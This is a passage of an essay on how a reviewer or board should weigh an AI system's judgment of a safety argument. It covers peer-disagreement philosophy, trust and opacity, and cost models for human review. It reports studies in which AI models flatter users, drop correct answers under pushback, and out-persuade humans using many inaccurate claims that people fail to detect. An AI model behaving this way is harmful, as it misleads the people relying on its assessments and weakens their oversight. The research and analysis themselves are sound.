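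The four pages raise both kinds of question. One standard can be more accurate than another about whether twenty similar tests support a prediction, and an unfamiliar standard may be better. But "the model will behave well" contains an ethical term. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. People have only a rough idea of where emotional persuasion becomes manipulation, and a very capable AI system would face cases unlike anything in human experience. It couldn't always ask people what they thought, because how it phrased the question might determine their answer.

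Suppose an AI system applies its own concept of manipulation without error, and that concept matches the reviewer's in 95% of familiar cases but only 60% of strange ones. For the reviewer's purposes, the system is 60% reliable on the strange cases. This difference in standards lowers the weight of its verdict, because the verdict is partly about a different concept. The reviewer can look for such differences by giving the system borderline examples and comparing its answers with their own considered opinions. If Carlsmith is right about ethics, this comparison is closer to a real check than it would be for a prediction, since the aim is to match a human concept.

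### A norm that undermines itself

Philosophers who have read the same papers, and who regard each other as equally capable, disagree about conciliationism. Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, sets out the trouble this causes:

1. If people who recognise each other as peers know that they disagree about a claim, they should suspend belief in it. (This is a simple form of conciliationism.)
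2. People who recognise each other as peers know that they disagree about conciliationism.
3. So they should suspend belief in conciliationism.

This shows that conciliationists can't rationally believe their own view while the dispute lasts, but it doesn't show that the view is false. Dixon compares someone who keeps asserting the view to a person who says that it is raining but that they don't believe it.

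Elga found a further difficulty, which arises when peers disagree about conciliationism itself. Gausselin explains it with Elga's example of two consumer magazines. *Consumer Reports* recommends buying only toaster X, and *Smart Shopper* recommends buying only toaster Y. *Consumer Reports* also recommends following only the advice of *Smart Shopper*, so nobody can follow all of *Consumer Reports*' advice. Similarly, a reviewer might move from 0.8 to 0.5 after a disagreement, as conciliationism requires, then disagree with peers about conciliationism and end up accepting the steadfast view, which lets them return to 0.8. If people should believe what they think they ought to believe, conciliationism has led the reviewer to two incompatible credences, 0.5 and 0.8.

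Elga exempts conciliationism from itself. He argues that any basic method for handling evidence must be dogmatic about its own correctness, because otherwise it could give inconsistent advice. You should therefore conciliate about everything except how to respond to disagreement. This requirement isn't ad hoc, since it applies to every basic method. But the reason to conciliate was that a peer is as likely to be right as you are. That seems just as true of a philosopher who rejects conciliationism, and the need for consistency is no evidence that the philosopher is wrong.

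Jonathan Matheson proposes instead that advice about which rule to follow takes priority over the advice each rule gives. On his proposal, if conciliationism leads someone to a rival view, they should follow the rival view. This removes the inconsistency, but conciliationists would then have to stop conciliating.

Christensen's more recent defence, which Gausselin also describes, drops the requirement that people believe what they think they ought to believe. In one example, a student named Dara has good reason to trust his professors about rationality, but they all teach a false theory on which past experience can show that a belief is accurate but never that it is rational. He can still expect his sandwich to nourish him rather than poison him, because past experience suggests that it will. Similarly, you might doubt that conciliating is rational but keep your credence at 0.5 because the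 person who disagreed with you is as accurate as you are. Christensen thinks it is usually irrational to hold a belief you doubt is rational, but not when, as in these cases, your reasons for doubting its rationality are not reasons to doubt its accuracy.

Dixon argues that no defence of conciliationism is likely to work, because peers will almost certainly dispute some premise or step in it. Simon Blessenohl, for instance, argued in 2015 that exemptions like Elga's are arbitrary. When peers dispute a premise or step, conciliationists must suspend belief in it by their own standard, so they can't rely on it. Replies that accept the problem but call it temporary or harmless also rest on premises that peers can dispute. Dixon concludes that conciliationism is almost certainly hopeless and that people should abandon it.

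Justin replies that disagreement doesn't always lead to suspended belief if peers adjust their credences. In his example, most peers are quite positive about a version of conciliationism and a few strongly reject it. If eight out of ten have a credence of 0.9 in it and two have 0.1, the average is 0.74, which might be enough for belief. So it can still be reasonable to believe a view, or accept an argument for it, when peers disagree about it.

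Whether Justin's example helps conciliationists depends on how philosophers divide over conciliationism. In 2009 Christensen described opinion as split roughly evenly. If five peers have credence 0.9 in conciliationism and five have 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the problem returns. The example shows that conciliationists could be entitled to their view, but not that they are today. Justin uses averaging only as an illustration and doesn't endorse it.

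The reviewer can take the AI system's verdict seriously without settling this dispute. The formula for disagreement follows from the rules of probability, given both parties' reliabilities, and doesn't assume that peers must always conciliate. Even Kelly, who rejects the equal weight view, counts other people's opinions as evidence. The formula does require estimating both reliabilities without relying on the disputed reasoning, and some steadfast philosophers would object to that. A reviewer who finds their objection plausible might revise their own view a little less. The self-undermining problem makes it less certain how much weight the AI system's verdict should have, but it gives no reason to think the system is less likely to be right.

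### A peer who denies being one

People can also disagree about who is a peer. Knoks, in *Conciliatory views, higher-order disagreements, and defeasible logic*, models such cases with rules that hold by default but that new information can cancel. If an object looks blue, you may conclude that it is blue. If you learn that a blue light is shining on it, you have to drop that inference, although you haven't learned that the object is some other colour. The model represents conciliationism by two rules of this kind:

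- If your best reasoning suggests that a claim is true, conclude that it is true.
- If you are in genuine disagreement about the claim, stop relying on that reasoning.

Suppose Francis, whom you consider a peer, disagrees with your prediction that Vanessa will get an A in her philosophy exam. Richard, whom you consider your equal at judging who is a peer, then tells you that Francis isn't your peer. In the model, you stop relying on your reasons for counting Francis as a peer, so his disagreement no longer counts against your prediction and you keep it. Thomas Mulligan, who devised the case in 2015, thought you should also lose confidence in your ability to judge people, including Vanessa. Knoks replies that Richard's opinion shows only that you may have misjudged Francis. That reply is a little too simple, because evidence that you may have misjudged one person is presumably some evidence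 that you misjudge people in general.

Mulligan also devised a case in which Jimmy tells Tom that they aren't peers. In the basic model, two rules then depend on each other in a circle. Jimmy's remark counts as a genuine disagreement only if he is Tom's peer, but a genuine disagreement cancels Tom's reasons for thinking that he is. No stable set of rules remains, and every claim follows, even absurd ones.

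Knoks blames the logic for this rather than conciliationism, because the same circle appears in cases that don't involve peers. Suppose Robert becomes unreliable whenever a pink elephant is near him, and he reports that the elephant beside him looks pink. If it is pink, you can't trust his report. Most people would stop relying on the report without concluding that reasoning had broken down. A revised model excludes any rule caught in such a circle. On that model, Tom shouldn't believe that Jimmy is a peer or that they genuinely disagree about it.

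Gausselin finds this a reasonable reply to Mulligan but adds an earlier disagreement that makes the case harder. Tom and Jimmy spend a summer studying a theory about what justifies beliefs. Tom concludes that it is false and Jimmy that it is true, so Tom suspends judgment. The next day Jimmy says that he isn't Tom's equal. If Tom's credence that Jimmy is a peer was 0.9 and Jimmy's is 0.1, giving the two credences equal weight moves Tom to 0.5. Tom no longer believes that Jimmy is a peer, so he seems free to reject the theory again. Yet he changed his mind about Jimmy only by treating him as a peer. Gausselin concludes that conciliationism gives Tom incompatible advice about the theory.

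The earlier solutions don't help here. Perhaps you can be dogmatic about a basic method, but not about whether a friend is a good judge, since that may depend on whether he has been drinking. Matheson's priority rule is for choosing between rules, but Tom has only one rule and doesn't know whether it applies. Dara could keep a belief he thought irrational because he still thought it accurate. Tom can't do the same, because his doubts about Jimmy are doubts about accuracy.

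Gausselin assumes that conciliationism still applies after Tom stops believing that Jimmy is a peer, because it depends on Tom's evidence rather than his beliefs. That seems right, but Jimmy's remark is now part of Tom's evidence, which therefore no longer supports treating Jimmy as a full peer. It is unclear, then, why the earlier advice to conciliate should still stand. Gausselin could answer that the remark carries weight only if it comes from a peer, but a poor judge may still know that he is a poor judge.

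### A verdict that comes with a warning

Gausselin writes about people, but the case also applies to an AI system that judges the four pages flawed and adds that nobody should trust its judgment on such questions. The reviewer then seems to be in Tom's position.

The circle arises only if the reviewer treats the warning as an instruction. They can instead treat it as evidence and ask how often good and bad judges give such warnings. Suppose again that the system is equally likely to be 90% or 50% reliable and that the reviewer is 70% reliable. Suppose also that a 90% reliable system would attach the warning to 40% of its verdicts and a 50% reliable system to 80%, whether or not the verdict is right. After seeing the warning, the reviewer should assign a one-third probability to the system being 90% reliable. This lowers the system's average reliability from 70% to about 63% and raises the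 probability that the reviewer is right about the four pages from 50% to about 57%.

The warning lowers the weight only to the extent that it is selective. If both kinds of system attached it to every verdict, it would carry no information and the weight would stay the same. If a system warned mainly when it was wrong, the warning would lower the weight greatly, and verdicts without one would deserve more weight. The company could check how selective the warnings are by comparing verdicts with and without them on questions that have known answers, though the pattern might not carry over to the four pages.

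### One requirement for people and another for AI systems

Some reviewers might refuse to listen to any AI system until someone can explain how it works. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that such demands are a double standard. They think people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People justify their decisions by citing reasons and aims, and nobody expects them to describe the activity of their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues argue that AI systems' decisions should be explained in a similar way, and that requiring an account of a system's inner workings may be a higher standard than is useful.

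In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. They discuss automated transport in particular.

One reason for a double standard is that people already know a lot about how other people think. A colleague who rejects an argument because the tests supporting it are too similar will probably object to the next argument with the same fault. An AI system that gives the same reason might not, so a reviewer needs more evidence to learn as much from it.

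Scale can also justify a stricter standard for an AI system than for a human reviewer. Suppose fifty reviewers judge twenty arguments each, and each reviewer has a 5% chance of a habit that spoils all their verdicts. On average, the habit will spoil 50 of the 1,000 verdicts. If one AI system with the same 5% chance judges all 1,000 arguments, the average is also 50, but the system will spoil either none of the verdicts or all of them. A company using the system therefore has good reason to examine it more closely than any one reviewer, even though each of its verdicts is as likely to be right as a reviewer's. The stricter standard applies to how much checking the company does before relying on the system, so it isn't a reason to give the system's verdicts less weight.

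Not knowing how a system works can lower the weight given to its judgment in another way, by reducing confidence that its skill carries over from checkable questions to hard-to-check ones. The earlier system is right 95% of the time if its skill carries over and 50% of the time if not. If the chance of carry-over is 60%, its expected reliability is 77%. If examining how it works raised that chance to 80%, its expected reliability would be 86%. But a colleague's good record also has to carry over to the four pages. A reviewer who asks about carry-over only when the judge is an AI system applies a double standard that this argument does not justify.

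It is fair to ask more of AI systems where they can provide it more easily. A colleague can read the four pages for the first time only once. The company can have an AI system read them afresh a hundred times in an afternoon, with a different sentence missing each time, and see which sentences its verdict depends on. The reviewer should give the verdict less weight if it depends on a sentence that has nothing to do with the tests. If it depends on the sentence that treats the twenty tests as independent, the reviewer may understand the system's verdict better than a colleague's.

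## How AI systems and people behave when they disagree

If the AI system objects to the four pages, the reviewer will probably argue back. The system may then defend, soften or drop its verdict, or the reviewer may accept it. Any of these outcomes can look like new evidence about the argument. How much evidence it provides depends on why models and people change their answers. Researchers have mostly studied this on questions with known answers.

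### What models do when a user objects

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested 14 AI models with 210 questions on seven subjects, including health, law and religion. A third of the questions asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. Each model answered, received a scripted objection such as "That's completely false", and replied once more. The objections were of six types and three strengths. Each model received 2,310 of them, which produced 32,340 replies in all.

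The models validated the user, for example by apologising or praising the objection, in 85% of replies, and openly pushed back in only 2%. Yet they kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%.

A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those left the claim unchanged, compared with 68% of the replies without an apology. A model that had changed its claim was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely to apologise as one that hadn't. A reviewer who reads "You're right, I apologise" should check whether the verdict has changed.

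Models referred people to another authority, such as a doctor or lawyer, in 28% of replies about advice, compared with 6% for facts and 3% for explanations. The rate reached 57% for health advice but was much lower for politics and religion, which have no obvious professional to refer people to. A referral doesn't show that the model has found anything wrong with its advice.

GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while DeepSeek 7B, a small older model, did so in 40%. In advice tasks, telling a model that it wasn't qualified to advise made it about 7 percentage points less likely than usual to keep its claim, while questioning its evidence made it about 9 points more likely to.

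These figures come from synthetic conversations. The objections were templates that took no account of whether the answer was right, so they gave the models no new information. Another AI model labelled the replies. It agreed with a human expert 71% of the time on whether a claim was kept, softened, dropped or replaced. Two human experts agreed with each other about as often (69%), so humans also find it hard to tell "kept" from "softened".

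The study also doesn't show how often the models were right to hold firm on explanations and advice. In a separate check of the factual questions, about 96% of the first answers were correct, so holding firm on those questions was usually right.

### From single questions to long conversations

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. In an early experiment that Alnasser and colleagues summarise, Laban and colleagues found that models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when a user simply asked whether they were sure, and accuracy fell by 17% on average. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a later study of questions without an agreed answer. In 48% of cases, the 11 models tested affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

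Newer models do much better on the early tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that 22 of 24 sycophancy rates on one older set of questions were 0%. Harder tests still find plenty of sycophancy, so these questions have probably become too easy to show differences between models.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user who keeps pressing over five messages and adapts to the tested model's replies. In 390 such conversations, another AI model judged whether the tested model had let the user's wishes distort its answer. Grok 4.6 failed in 26% of them, GPT-6 Astra in 27% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64%. The most common failure was giving up a well-supported position under pressure alone. Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply.

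These rates probably overstate what happens in ordinary use, because the team wrote the conversations to be difficult and, where it had two versions, preferred one that another model had already failed. Most of the failures were also mild. But the reviewer's wishes have had more opportunity to influence the system's fifth reply than its first, so a verdict that softens during a long argument isn't necessarily better considered.

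When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to prioritise accuracy, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27% to 3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64% to 7%. The models also became colder towards users who had shared something painful, which is a real drawback in a conversation about someone's family but probably acceptable in a review of safety arguments.

### What a retreat is worth

Suppose the AI system says "flawed", the reviewer objects without giving a reason, and the system switches to "sound". Whether this supports the reviewer depends on how readily the system drops right verdicts compared with wrong ones. Let r be the proportion of its first verdicts that are right, and let d₁ and d₂ be the chances that it drops a right verdict and a wrong one under this kind of pressure. Then

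P(first verdict right | it retreats) = r·d₁ / [r·d₁ + (1 − r)·d₂].

Suppose a system's first verdicts are right 70% of the time. If it abandons 10% of its right verdicts and 60% of its wrong ones, the probability that a verdict was right falls to 28% once the system abandons it. If it abandons 65% of its right verdicts and 50% of its wrong ones, that probability rises to about 75%. In the second case, the system's change of verdict would give the reviewer more reason to worry about the four pages.

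When users push back, some AI models drop wrong answers more often than right ones, and others do the reverse. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models by replaying each conversation with and without one line of pushback, about 760,000 times in all. Some conversations were about arithmetic problems, so a changed answer could be identified as a correction or a mistake. When a user expressed fair confidence in the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped right answers more often, by about 16 points.

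The difference seems to be whether the model redid the problem. Under most kinds of pushback, Sonnet 4.6 usually wrote out new calculations, and about 85% to 94% of the replies with new calculations ended on the correct answer. Most of Haiku 4.5's reversals came without any visible work. So a reversal with new calculations deserves more attention than a bare "on reflection, you're right".

For hard-to-check claims, the nearest equivalent to redoing a calculation is giving a specific reason, such as a sentence in the four pages that the system had overlooked.

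Huang and Zhang also used 240 short moral stories, asking whether what the narrator did was wrong. Here they measured only movement, since they didn't treat any answer as the truth. Three results bear on the reviewer's situation:

- GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash were among the models that a contrary opinion moved most on the moral stories, yet they barely moved on arithmetic. A company that tested only arithmetic would have thought them steady.
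- Pushback had a much larger effect, by roughly 40 points, on stories where a model's own repeated answers were already split. But certainty was no guarantee. Claude Sonnet 5 said 21 times out of 21 that pouring water on a wound to clean it was acceptable, then said it was wrong after one line of disagreement.
- Models that gave way to a user who stated the opposite opinion were mostly not the ones that gave way to a user who merely questioned the answer. The two rankings were almost unrelated.

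The first result is another reason to doubt that good behaviour on checkable questions carries over to hard-to-check ones. The third result means that a system can pass an "are you sure?" test and still abandon its answer when the reviewer says what they think. However, most of the models ran without extended reasoning, and they might be steadier with it.

### Firm or just stubborn

An AI system that never changes its answer isn't necessarily the best adviser, because it can't correct its mistakes. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that supported a particular answer. Half the time the claim was right and the model's original answer was wrong. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the prompt attributed the same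 suggestion to a trustworthy source, such as an expert or a textbook, the figures were 27% and 98%.

Opus 5 often ignored good sources as well as bad ones, even when the good ones were right (the 27% figure), so its independence is less admirable than it looks. If a system is initially right 70% of the time, and it drops 10% of its right verdicts and 15% of its wrong ones, the formula gives a probability of only about 71% that a verdict it keeps is right. A reviewer therefore learns almost nothing from the system's persistence.

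Shapira and colleagues also found that models followed a user's false claim about as often when told that only an independent grader would read the reply. The models seem to have given the user's opinion too much weight as evidence, not just tried to please the user. A conciliationist who overestimates a peer makes roughly the same mistake. The reviewer therefore has a reason to keep their own opinion out of the first question, even with a system that has no tendency to flatter.

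Training a system to resist unsupported pushback can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes when shown good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports on small open models trained to keep correct answers under such pushback. On one set of questions, the training made a Llama model's unwarranted reversals 33 percentage points less frequent, but the model also corrected wrong answers about 50 points less often after seeing good evidence. Training for both resistance and correction only partly solved this. Larger models may behave differently, but anyone who tests a system for sycophancy should also test whether a good argument can change its answer.

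### How people use AI advice

People make two opposite mistakes with AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In a 2024 study of the costs of over-reliance, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck found that people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

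The same people can both reject correct advice and follow incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right on 75% of trials. Without explanations, participants followed 70% of the correct advice and overrode 40% of the incorrect advice, so they responded appropriately on about 62% of trials. Always following the AI would have raised that to 75%. Participants lost more by rejecting correct advice than they gained by rejecting incorrect advice, much as the track-record argument for preemption predicts for people who weigh advice badly.

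People's initial confidence also affects whether they adopt an AI's recommendation. In a study of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of initial confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation. This is reasonable if more confident people are more often right.

Feedback can correct some of this. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people adjusted their reliance to a model's accuracy after only a few rounds. However, they saw the right answer each time, which the reviewer of the four pages does not.

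*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to suspend judgment, even when the advice was wrong and they earned money for accuracy. In one experiment, access to the advice lowered the proportion of correct answers by about 18 percentage points and made people much more confident. On a question like whether the four pages are sound, "I don't know" may often be the best answer available, but a reviewer who would have given that answer when working alone might not give it after reading a fluent verdict.

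### Whether explanations and stated confidence help

Explanations have mostly failed to help people tell good advice from bad, even though one might expect a bad verdict to come with worse reasons. In the experiment with 75% correct advice, explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 70% to 75%. But people overrode incorrect advice 38% of the time with explanations and 40% without, a difference that could be chance. Explanations made people follow the AI more, which helped because the AI was mostly right. The same increase in trust would do harm if the AI were mostly wrong.

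Other experiments had similar results. In the study of 27 people, explanations increased confidence but didn't make people more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes work by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Some kinds of explanation seem to help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. *Is That Clear?* (2026) recounts an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on the AI, while links to sources helped people reject its wrong answers. Both the cited evidence and the links point to something a person can inspect.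 The experiments give little reason to expect a longer defence of a judgment call, such as how much weight the twenty tests deserve, to help the reviewer assess it.

Stated confidence raises a similar difficulty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI expressed high certainty, whichever explanation they saw, if any. The effect was small, at 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. People evidently take stated confidence into account, and they should if the system is well calibrated. But on claims without known answers, the reviewer can't tell whether "90% sure" deserves more weight than "60% sure".

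### Why being persuaded is weak evidence

The reviewer might ignore tone and confidence and ask only whether the AI system's argument convinces them. The better the system is at convincing people of false claims, the less the reviewer can trust this test.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated. The conversations lasted about 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

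The AI systems moved opinions further than every group of humans. They beat randomly chosen laypeople by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters, who included four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, researched them for about eight hours each and stood to win up to £1,000. Even after coaching that let them practise against the AI, they remained about 4 points behind. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the unrelated chat, canvassers raised donations by about 7p per person and the AI by about 21p.

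The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters'. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation without the limit and about 12 with it. Across all human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants could barely detect inaccurate claims. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

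Someone could have checked those claims with a web search. If people can't notice false statements of fact in a 14-minute conversation, they are unlikely to notice a subtly bad inference about untested situations.

A more persuasive critic's successes can also be less informative. A clumsy critic might convince the reviewer with 40% of good objections and 10% of bad ones, so a good objection is four times as likely to convince as a bad one. A brilliant critic might convince the reviewer with 90% of good objections and 60% of bad ones, so a good objection is only 1.5 times as likely to convince. The brilliant critic's failures are more informative, because a bad objection is four times as likely to fail as a good one (40% versus 10%). If a very persuasive system does its best to show that an argument is flawed and a reviewer who has listened fairly isn't convinced, that is some evidence that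 the argument is sound.

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments don't measure these rates for technical arguments. Their participants were paid volunteers who often had little at stake, and the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade. The reviewer instead asks the system for an honest assessment, and a specialist reading a four-page document has more time to think than someone in a live chat. Five to ten months after the experiments, the AI's average effect on opinions had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to about zero. But the reviewer has to report to the board long before such an effect would fade.

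The reviewer can be less swayed by how much the system writes by asking for its most serious objection in fifty words, then checking the facts that objection relies on. This doesn't make the system more accurate, but it does make the system less persuasive and gives the reviewer something short enough to examine.

Discussion can also produce agreement that is weak evidence that the verdict is right. After an hour of argument, the reviewer and the AI system might both say "sound" because the reviewer repeated that view until the system gave in, or both say "flawed" because the system made so many claims that the reviewer gave in. The formula for disagreement treats the two verdicts' errors as independent, which they no longer are after such a discussion. If each side records a verdict beforehand, the board can at least see which side changed its verdict and ask why.

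## How much weight to give an AI assessment

The board has two verdicts on the four pages and must decide how much weight to give the AI system's. People often ask whether they can trust an AI system, but only some meanings of "trust" matter to the board's decision.

### Trust and reliance

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance, following Annette Baier's 1986 work. As Koskinen explains it, someone you trust can betray you, but something you merely rely on can only disappoint you. For example, a colleague who promises to read the four pages but signs them off unread has betrayed the reviewer, while a thermometer that sticks at 19 degrees hasn't wronged anyone.

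On "thick" accounts of trust, it makes sense to trust only those who can take responsibility for what they do. "Thin" accounts, such as Philip Nickel's, require less. On his account, you trust something if you think it is worth relying on and that you are entitled to rely on it, so you can trust a machine. Starke and Ienca describe a similar split over medical AI in *Misplaced trust and distrust*, where sceptics call trust in nonhuman agents a category error. Ryan, whose argument the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, denies that AI can be trustworthy. An AI system can meet a purely rational account, which treats trust as a prediction about what someone will do, but Ryan counts that as reliance rather than trust. It can't meet accounts that require goodwill or moral responsibility.

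Alvarado argues in *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?* (2022) that if AI deserves any trust, it is only epistemic trust, the kind people give a source purely for its capacity to provide information. A board could then trust the AI system about whether an argument is sound without expecting it to be loyal or keep promises. But this kind of trust is close to reliance, and like reliance it would require evidence that the system is usually right. *Caveat usor* (2023) adds that nobody should trust an AI system blindly, however well designed, because the judgment that it deserves trust can always be wrong.

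The board's credence depends on how likely each verdict is to be right, so the choice of word makes little difference to it. Thick trust affects that likelihood only indirectly, by making a colleague who knows the board is counting on her more likely to read carefully.

### Who can answer for an opaque system

Koskinen thinks the distinction creates a problem for science. Scientists on a research team divide their work so finely that none of them can check all of it, and they have to trust that their colleagues were honest and careful. They can also use an instrument they don't understand, as long as somebody understands it and takes responsibility for it. In the same way, people who cross a bridge trust its engineers.

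Many AI systems break this arrangement because they are what Koskinen, following Paul Humphreys, calls "essentially epistemically opaque". Their computations are so fast and complex that no human could know everything relevant about them, so even the developers can't vouch for them as engineers can vouch for a bridge. In one of Koskinen's examples, researchers designed a small printed patch that looks to people like a jumble of colours. Image classifiers label any picture containing the patch as a toaster, whatever else is in it, and it isn't entirely clear why. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how scientists' dependence on such systems fits with the trust that science requires.

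Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies to Koskinen that "taking responsibility" for a system can mean either fully understanding its inner workings or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Peters thinks Koskinen's argument needs the first meaning, which is too demanding. Parents are responsible for a three-year-old's behaviour without understanding the child's brain. Researchers don't fully understand their own thinking either, and scientific communities cope by training them, checking their methods and repeating their studies. Independent auditors could check AI systems in similar ways. Peters also worries that the first meaning would excuse developers from responsibility for their own products.

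In a passage that Peters quotes, Koskinen distinguishes opaque minds from opaque machines. The justification of a scientific claim has to be public so that others can scrutinise it, and an opaque system's output may have no such justification. Peters answers that the reasons researchers give may also be rationalisations they made up afterwards.

Peters seems right that responsibility doesn't require full understanding, but his solution is hard to apply to the four pages. Opacity does no harm where people can inspect the AI system's reasons, but they have to rely partly on its judgment about how much the twenty tests prove. Someone who takes responsibility for that judgment in Peters's second sense must make sure it is reliable, and it is unclear how they could do that without known answers to check it against.

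*Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample to Koskinen's view that dependence on opaque systems requires thick trust. AlphaFold2 is a good example of justified reliance, but researchers can compare its predictions with shapes they have measured in the laboratory, so it is more like the chess engine than a judge of hard-to-check arguments.

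### What to believe and what to do

The board can sometimes decide what to do without settling how much weight the AI system's verdict deserves. Suppose releasing a model that misbehaves would do the company 100 units of harm, while a month's delay would do 5 units of harm and allow the company to find and fix any fault. The company should then release the model now only if it is more than 95% confident that the model will behave well.

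If the board gives the AI system's verdict little weight, its credence might be 0.9, and if it gives the verdict a lot of weight, 0.7. Both figures are below 0.95, so the board should delay either way. If the two figures were 0.97 and 0.9, the decision would depend on the weight, and the board would have a reason to spend money on estimating it better.

A board that delays at a credence of 0.9 still thinks the model will probably behave well, so its members shouldn't treat the delay as evidence that the model will behave badly when they meet next month.

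### When a human review pays

Suppose the company now uses the AI system to assess many arguments and has to decide whether a person should review each verdict. An error that nobody catches costs 100, a review costs 5, and reviewers catch 60% of errors. If r is the system's reliability, a review saves on average

(1 − r) × 0.6 × 100.

A review is worth its cost if the system is 90% reliable, because it saves 6, but not if the system is 95% reliable, because it then saves only 3. The company breaks even at about 91.7% reliability.

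So the rule is only as good as the estimate of r, and nobody knows r for hard-to-check claims. Even with an answer key, r would be difficult to measure precisely enough. On a test of 100 questions, a system that is 90% reliable has about a 32% chance of getting 92 or more right, and a company that relied on that score would drop reviews worth paying for.

A company that is unsure of r should use the probability-weighted average. Suppose it thinks the system has an 80% chance of being 95% reliable and a 20% chance of being only 60% reliable. The average is 88%, so a review saves 7.2 and is worth its cost, even though the system is probably reliable enough not to need one.

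The company can avoid estimating r if it reviews a random sample of verdicts and counts the errors that reviewers catch. If they catch three per 100 verdicts, a review saves 3 on average, whatever r is. But the company can't tell from this count how many errors remain. The system might be 95% reliable, with reviewers who catch 60% of its errors and miss two per 100 verdicts, or 90% reliable, with reviewers who catch 30% and miss seven.

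When claims are hard to check, it is also unclear whether a reviewer who overturns a verdict has caught an error or made one. Suppose reviewers wrongly overturn 2% of correct verdicts, and that each such mistake also costs 100. With a 90% reliable system, a review then gains 6 and loses 1.8 on average, so its net gain of 4.2 no longer covers its cost of 5.

The stakes can matter more than any of this. If an undetected error would cost 10,000, and reviewers don't overturn correct verdicts, a review is worthwhile unless the system is more than 99.9% reliable. A wrong verdict of "sound" could lead to a dangerous release, while a wrong verdict of "flawed" might lead only to a delay, so reviewers with limited time should usually spend more of it on verdicts of "sound".

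### How errors accumulate

Assessing a long argument takes many judgments. If an AI system makes ten, each with a 95% chance of being right, and its errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If an argument depends on twenty independent judgments, each 95% reliable, the chance that all of them are right is about 36%. Even with only ten judgments, each would need to be about 99.5% reliable for a 95% chance that all are right. A system that does well on single questions can therefore be unreliable on a long argument.

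When errors overlap, assuming they are independent understates the chance that a long chain of judgments is free of errors. If the system's errors always came together, all ten judgments would be right 95% of the time. The same assumption overstates the reliability of several judges voting on one question.

Not every error ruins the conclusion. A conclusion that would survive any one mistake is safe about 91% of the time if the errors are independent. An argument with several separate supports can therefore be much safer than one in which each step depends on the one before.

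Reviewing a single step of a long chain of reasoning achieves little. If a chain has ten steps, each 95% reliable, a review that catches 60% of errors raises one step's reliability to 98%. The chance that all ten steps are right rises only from about 60% to 62%, because any of the other nine may still be wrong. Reviewing all ten raises it to about 82%. If each review costs 5, reviewing all ten costs 50. That saves only about 22 on average if a wrong conclusion costs 100, but about 218 if it costs 1,000.

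### Splitting the assessment

The reviewer doesn't have to give every part of the AI system's assessment the same weight. Suppose it says that the four pages are flawed because

- they report the twenty results correctly, but all twenty come from one automated test program;
- most of the tests used nearly the same prompts;
- the company chose the tests after seeing how the model behaved;
- tests this similar are weak evidence about situations they didn't cover.

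The reviewer can check the first three claims against the company's records, and once they have, the system's reliability on those claims no longer matters. Nobody can check the fourth claim that way, so the weight the reviewer gives it has to depend on how well the system judges such questions.

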